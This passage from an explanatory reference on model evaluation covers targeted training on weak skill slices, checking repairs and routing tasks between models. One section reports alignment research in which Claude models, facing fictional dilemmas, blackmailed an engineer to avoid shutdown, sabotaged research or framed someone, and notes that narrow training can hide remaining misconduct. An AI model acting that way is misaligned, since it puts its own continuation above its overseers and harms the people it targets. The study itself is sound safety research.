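Excess errors are errors above the model's average rate. The extra loss in pairs measures how far accuracy falls when a problem combines two operations. For triples, if adding counting to a problem lowers accuracy by 10%, adding comparison lowers it by 15%, and adding both lowers it by 40%, the extra loss is 15% (40 − 10 − 15). Reliability gives less weight to combinations with few problems.

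They then trained two versions of the model on 100 billion tokens each, with the same mixture of subjects. Each version's data included 10 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics examples from the same pool of 15 billion. The control version used an ordinary selection from this pool, while the targeted version favoured examples that matched the weak combinations.

| | Starting model | Control | Targeted |
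|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 128 attempts | 6.67% | 6.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2026, 128 attempts | 0% | 6.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.73% |
| AIME 2026, one attempt | 0% | 0.08% | 0.47% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 69.67% | 69.90% | 68.61% |
| MATH | 41.92% | 42.48% | 42.82% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.59% | 37.80% | 40.85% |
| MBPP (programming) | 48.00% | 47.80% | 46.00% |

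AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 problems each year. With 128 attempts at each problem, the targeted version solved eight problems from each year and the control solved two. The result is more persuasive because the diagnosis did not use these problems. But 128 attempts help only someone who can recognize the right answer among them, and with a single attempt the model still failed more than 99% of the time. The study also compares only one training run of each kind, so it doesn't measure how much runs differ by chance.

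Li and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the gains are concentrated on the operations they targeted. On the 9,304 problems, the targeted version beat the control by an average of 0.33 points on single operations, 0.16 on pairs and 0.19 on triples, compared with about 0.24 points across all the problems. The pattern was similar with 128 attempts on MATH500, a smaller set of problems, where the weakest triples gained 4.47 points and the whole test gained 3.80.

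The experiment shows that which examples are chosen can matter, but choosing difficult problems with several steps, without any diagnosis, might have worked just as well. A third training run with examples chosen that way would show whether the slices added any benefit.

### When training improves only the test

A developer can also fix a weak slice so narrowly that the underlying fault remains. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, the company's models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in such dilemmas.

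| Training examples | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of why | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with better explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set, the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet training on it matched the best result with about 1/28 of the text. Separate automated audits then covered a wider range of misconduct. In those audits, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

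Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The fictional dilemmas work like a slice, because a small set of items represents a much wider range of situations. Training on close copies of those items raises the score but makes it a less reliable measure of behavior across that range. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it leaves developers less able to detect remaining misconduct.

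The quality of the reasoning in the advice examples mattered a great deal, so their difference from the test was not the only reason they worked. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out that rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

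Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The orange-cone fault was also narrow. Developers can test outside the slice to find out whether a weakness is narrow or broad. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues used small and mid-sized Claude models, so larger models may respond differently.

### Checking a repair

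These cases suggest that a developer should score the old and the new model on fresh items from the slice, on related slices and on the whole test. Suppose a model scores lowest on a slice of 50 multi-threading tasks, and the developer trains it on similar tasks. The results below are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The original 50 tasks | 60% | 82% |
| 300 fresh multi-threading tasks | 68% | 76% |
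| 300 tasks on shared databases | 70% | 74% |
| Everything else in the test | 75.0% | 74.6% |

The gain is 22 points on the original tasks but eight on the fresh ones. The old model also does better on the fresh tasks than on the original ones, as expected when a developer picks the lowest of many scores. Programs that share a database raise some of the same problems as programs with several threads, so a gain on those programs would suggest the model had learned something general. With 300 tasks, though, a four-point gain could be due to chance.

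The small loss in the last row may matter most. If multi-threading makes up 5% of a user's work, an eight-point gain there adds 0.4 points to the user's overall success rate. A loss of 0.4 points on the other 95% cancels almost all of that gain. Few test sets are large enough to detect a loss that small, so a developer has good reason to leave a rare weakness alone unless its failures are serious.

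EvalTree's training gain persisted on fresh items. A control, like the one in Li and colleagues' study, is also useful. If a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data gains just as much on the fresh items, the developer did not need the slice to get that gain.

### Sending each task to the stronger model

Choosing a model for each slice avoids the side effects of retraining, but it gains nothing if one model leads on every slice. In the invented example at the start of this reference, model A scored 90% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, while model B scored 80% and 60%. On a test with 70% easy items, sending the easy ones to A and the hard ones to B gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%, compared with 75% for A alone. Even if the user sent a fifth of each kind of item to the wrong model, the score would be 78.4%.

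*Routing* means automatically assigning each item to a model. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) based routing on what they call skill-slices. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, most of which involve images. After each step, it named the skill used in increasingly specific terms, such as "visual recognition", then "symbol identification", then "treble clef recognition".

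The researchers then pooled items that needed the same skill across benchmarks, which produced 278 slices with at least 100 items each. Three other models judged 94.1% of the skills they checked to be relevant, and people judged 95.7% of a smaller sample relevant. The skills were about as likely to be relevant when GPT-4o had got the answer wrong as when it had got it right.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall scores within 0.4 points of one another, but their accuracy on individual skills differed much more. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at calculating molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

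To route an item, Moayeri and colleagues calculated a score for each model from its results on all the other items:

routing score = sum of (slice score ÷ slice size) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ slice size)

A model's routing score for a question is its average accuracy on the skills the question needs, with each skill weighted by the inverse of its slice size. Smaller slices count for more because their skills are more specific. Suppose a chemistry question needs molar mass, which has 100 items in its slice, and arithmetic, which has 1,000. Molar mass then counts ten times as much. A model that scores 80% on molar mass and 70% on arithmetic has a routing score of 79%, while one that scores 65% and 78% gets 66%, so the question goes to the first model.

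Routing raised accuracy by up to 3.2% over using one model for everything, and by 3.5% to 6.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test without images. The MMLU-Pro result is more interesting because most of the other items included images. Each model's skill scores on MMLU-Pro correlated strongly (0.79 or more) with its scores for the same skills on the image tests, so the differences between models were not limited to one kind of question.

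All three models are now several generations old, and their strengths can't be used to predict those of current models. The method also requires GPT-4o to write a solution before the program can choose a model, and a user who has paid for that solution may not want to pay for another.

### Routing in 2026

Newer systems try to reduce such costs. *Trust by Design* (2026) presents BELLA, which uses a critic's comments on each model's answers to learn that model's skills. It then weighs those skills against price to recommend a model, and explains its choice.

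*LLMRouterBench* (2026), the broadest comparison, reports less encouraging results. It tested routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets. The models had complementary strengths, but most routing methods performed about equally well. Several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All the methods fell far short of an ideal router that always picks a model with the right answer.

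Part of that shortfall may be impossible to close, because an ideal router's score also counts lucky answers. *SkillEval* (2026), which routes by skill profile, argues for choosing a model for each question because at least one small model was right where the strongest model was wrong on 723 of its 1,905 test items (38.0%). However, luck can easily look like specialization in such a count.

The strongest model scored 61.57%, so it failed 732 items. Small models therefore "rescued" all but nine of these. Specialized skill is unlikely to explain so many rescues. If 15 models guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Guessing is a poor explanation for the 156 MATH items, where models must produce their own answers, but lucky runs can still occur there, as they probably did in the SWE-bench comparison of OpenHands and PatchPilot.

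A router can't predict which model will answer correctly by luck, so counts of this kind overstate what routing could achieve. Running each model several times would distinguish luck from skill here too.

For most users, it is safer to use a profile to divide work among models by broad category than to route every item. Broad categories contain more test items, which makes small differences between models easier to measure correctly. If one model's true score on a slice is 75% and another's is 70%, the weaker model will score higher on a 50-item test more than a quarter of the time. Before adopting any division of work, users should compare it on fresh tasks with using the strongest model for everything.
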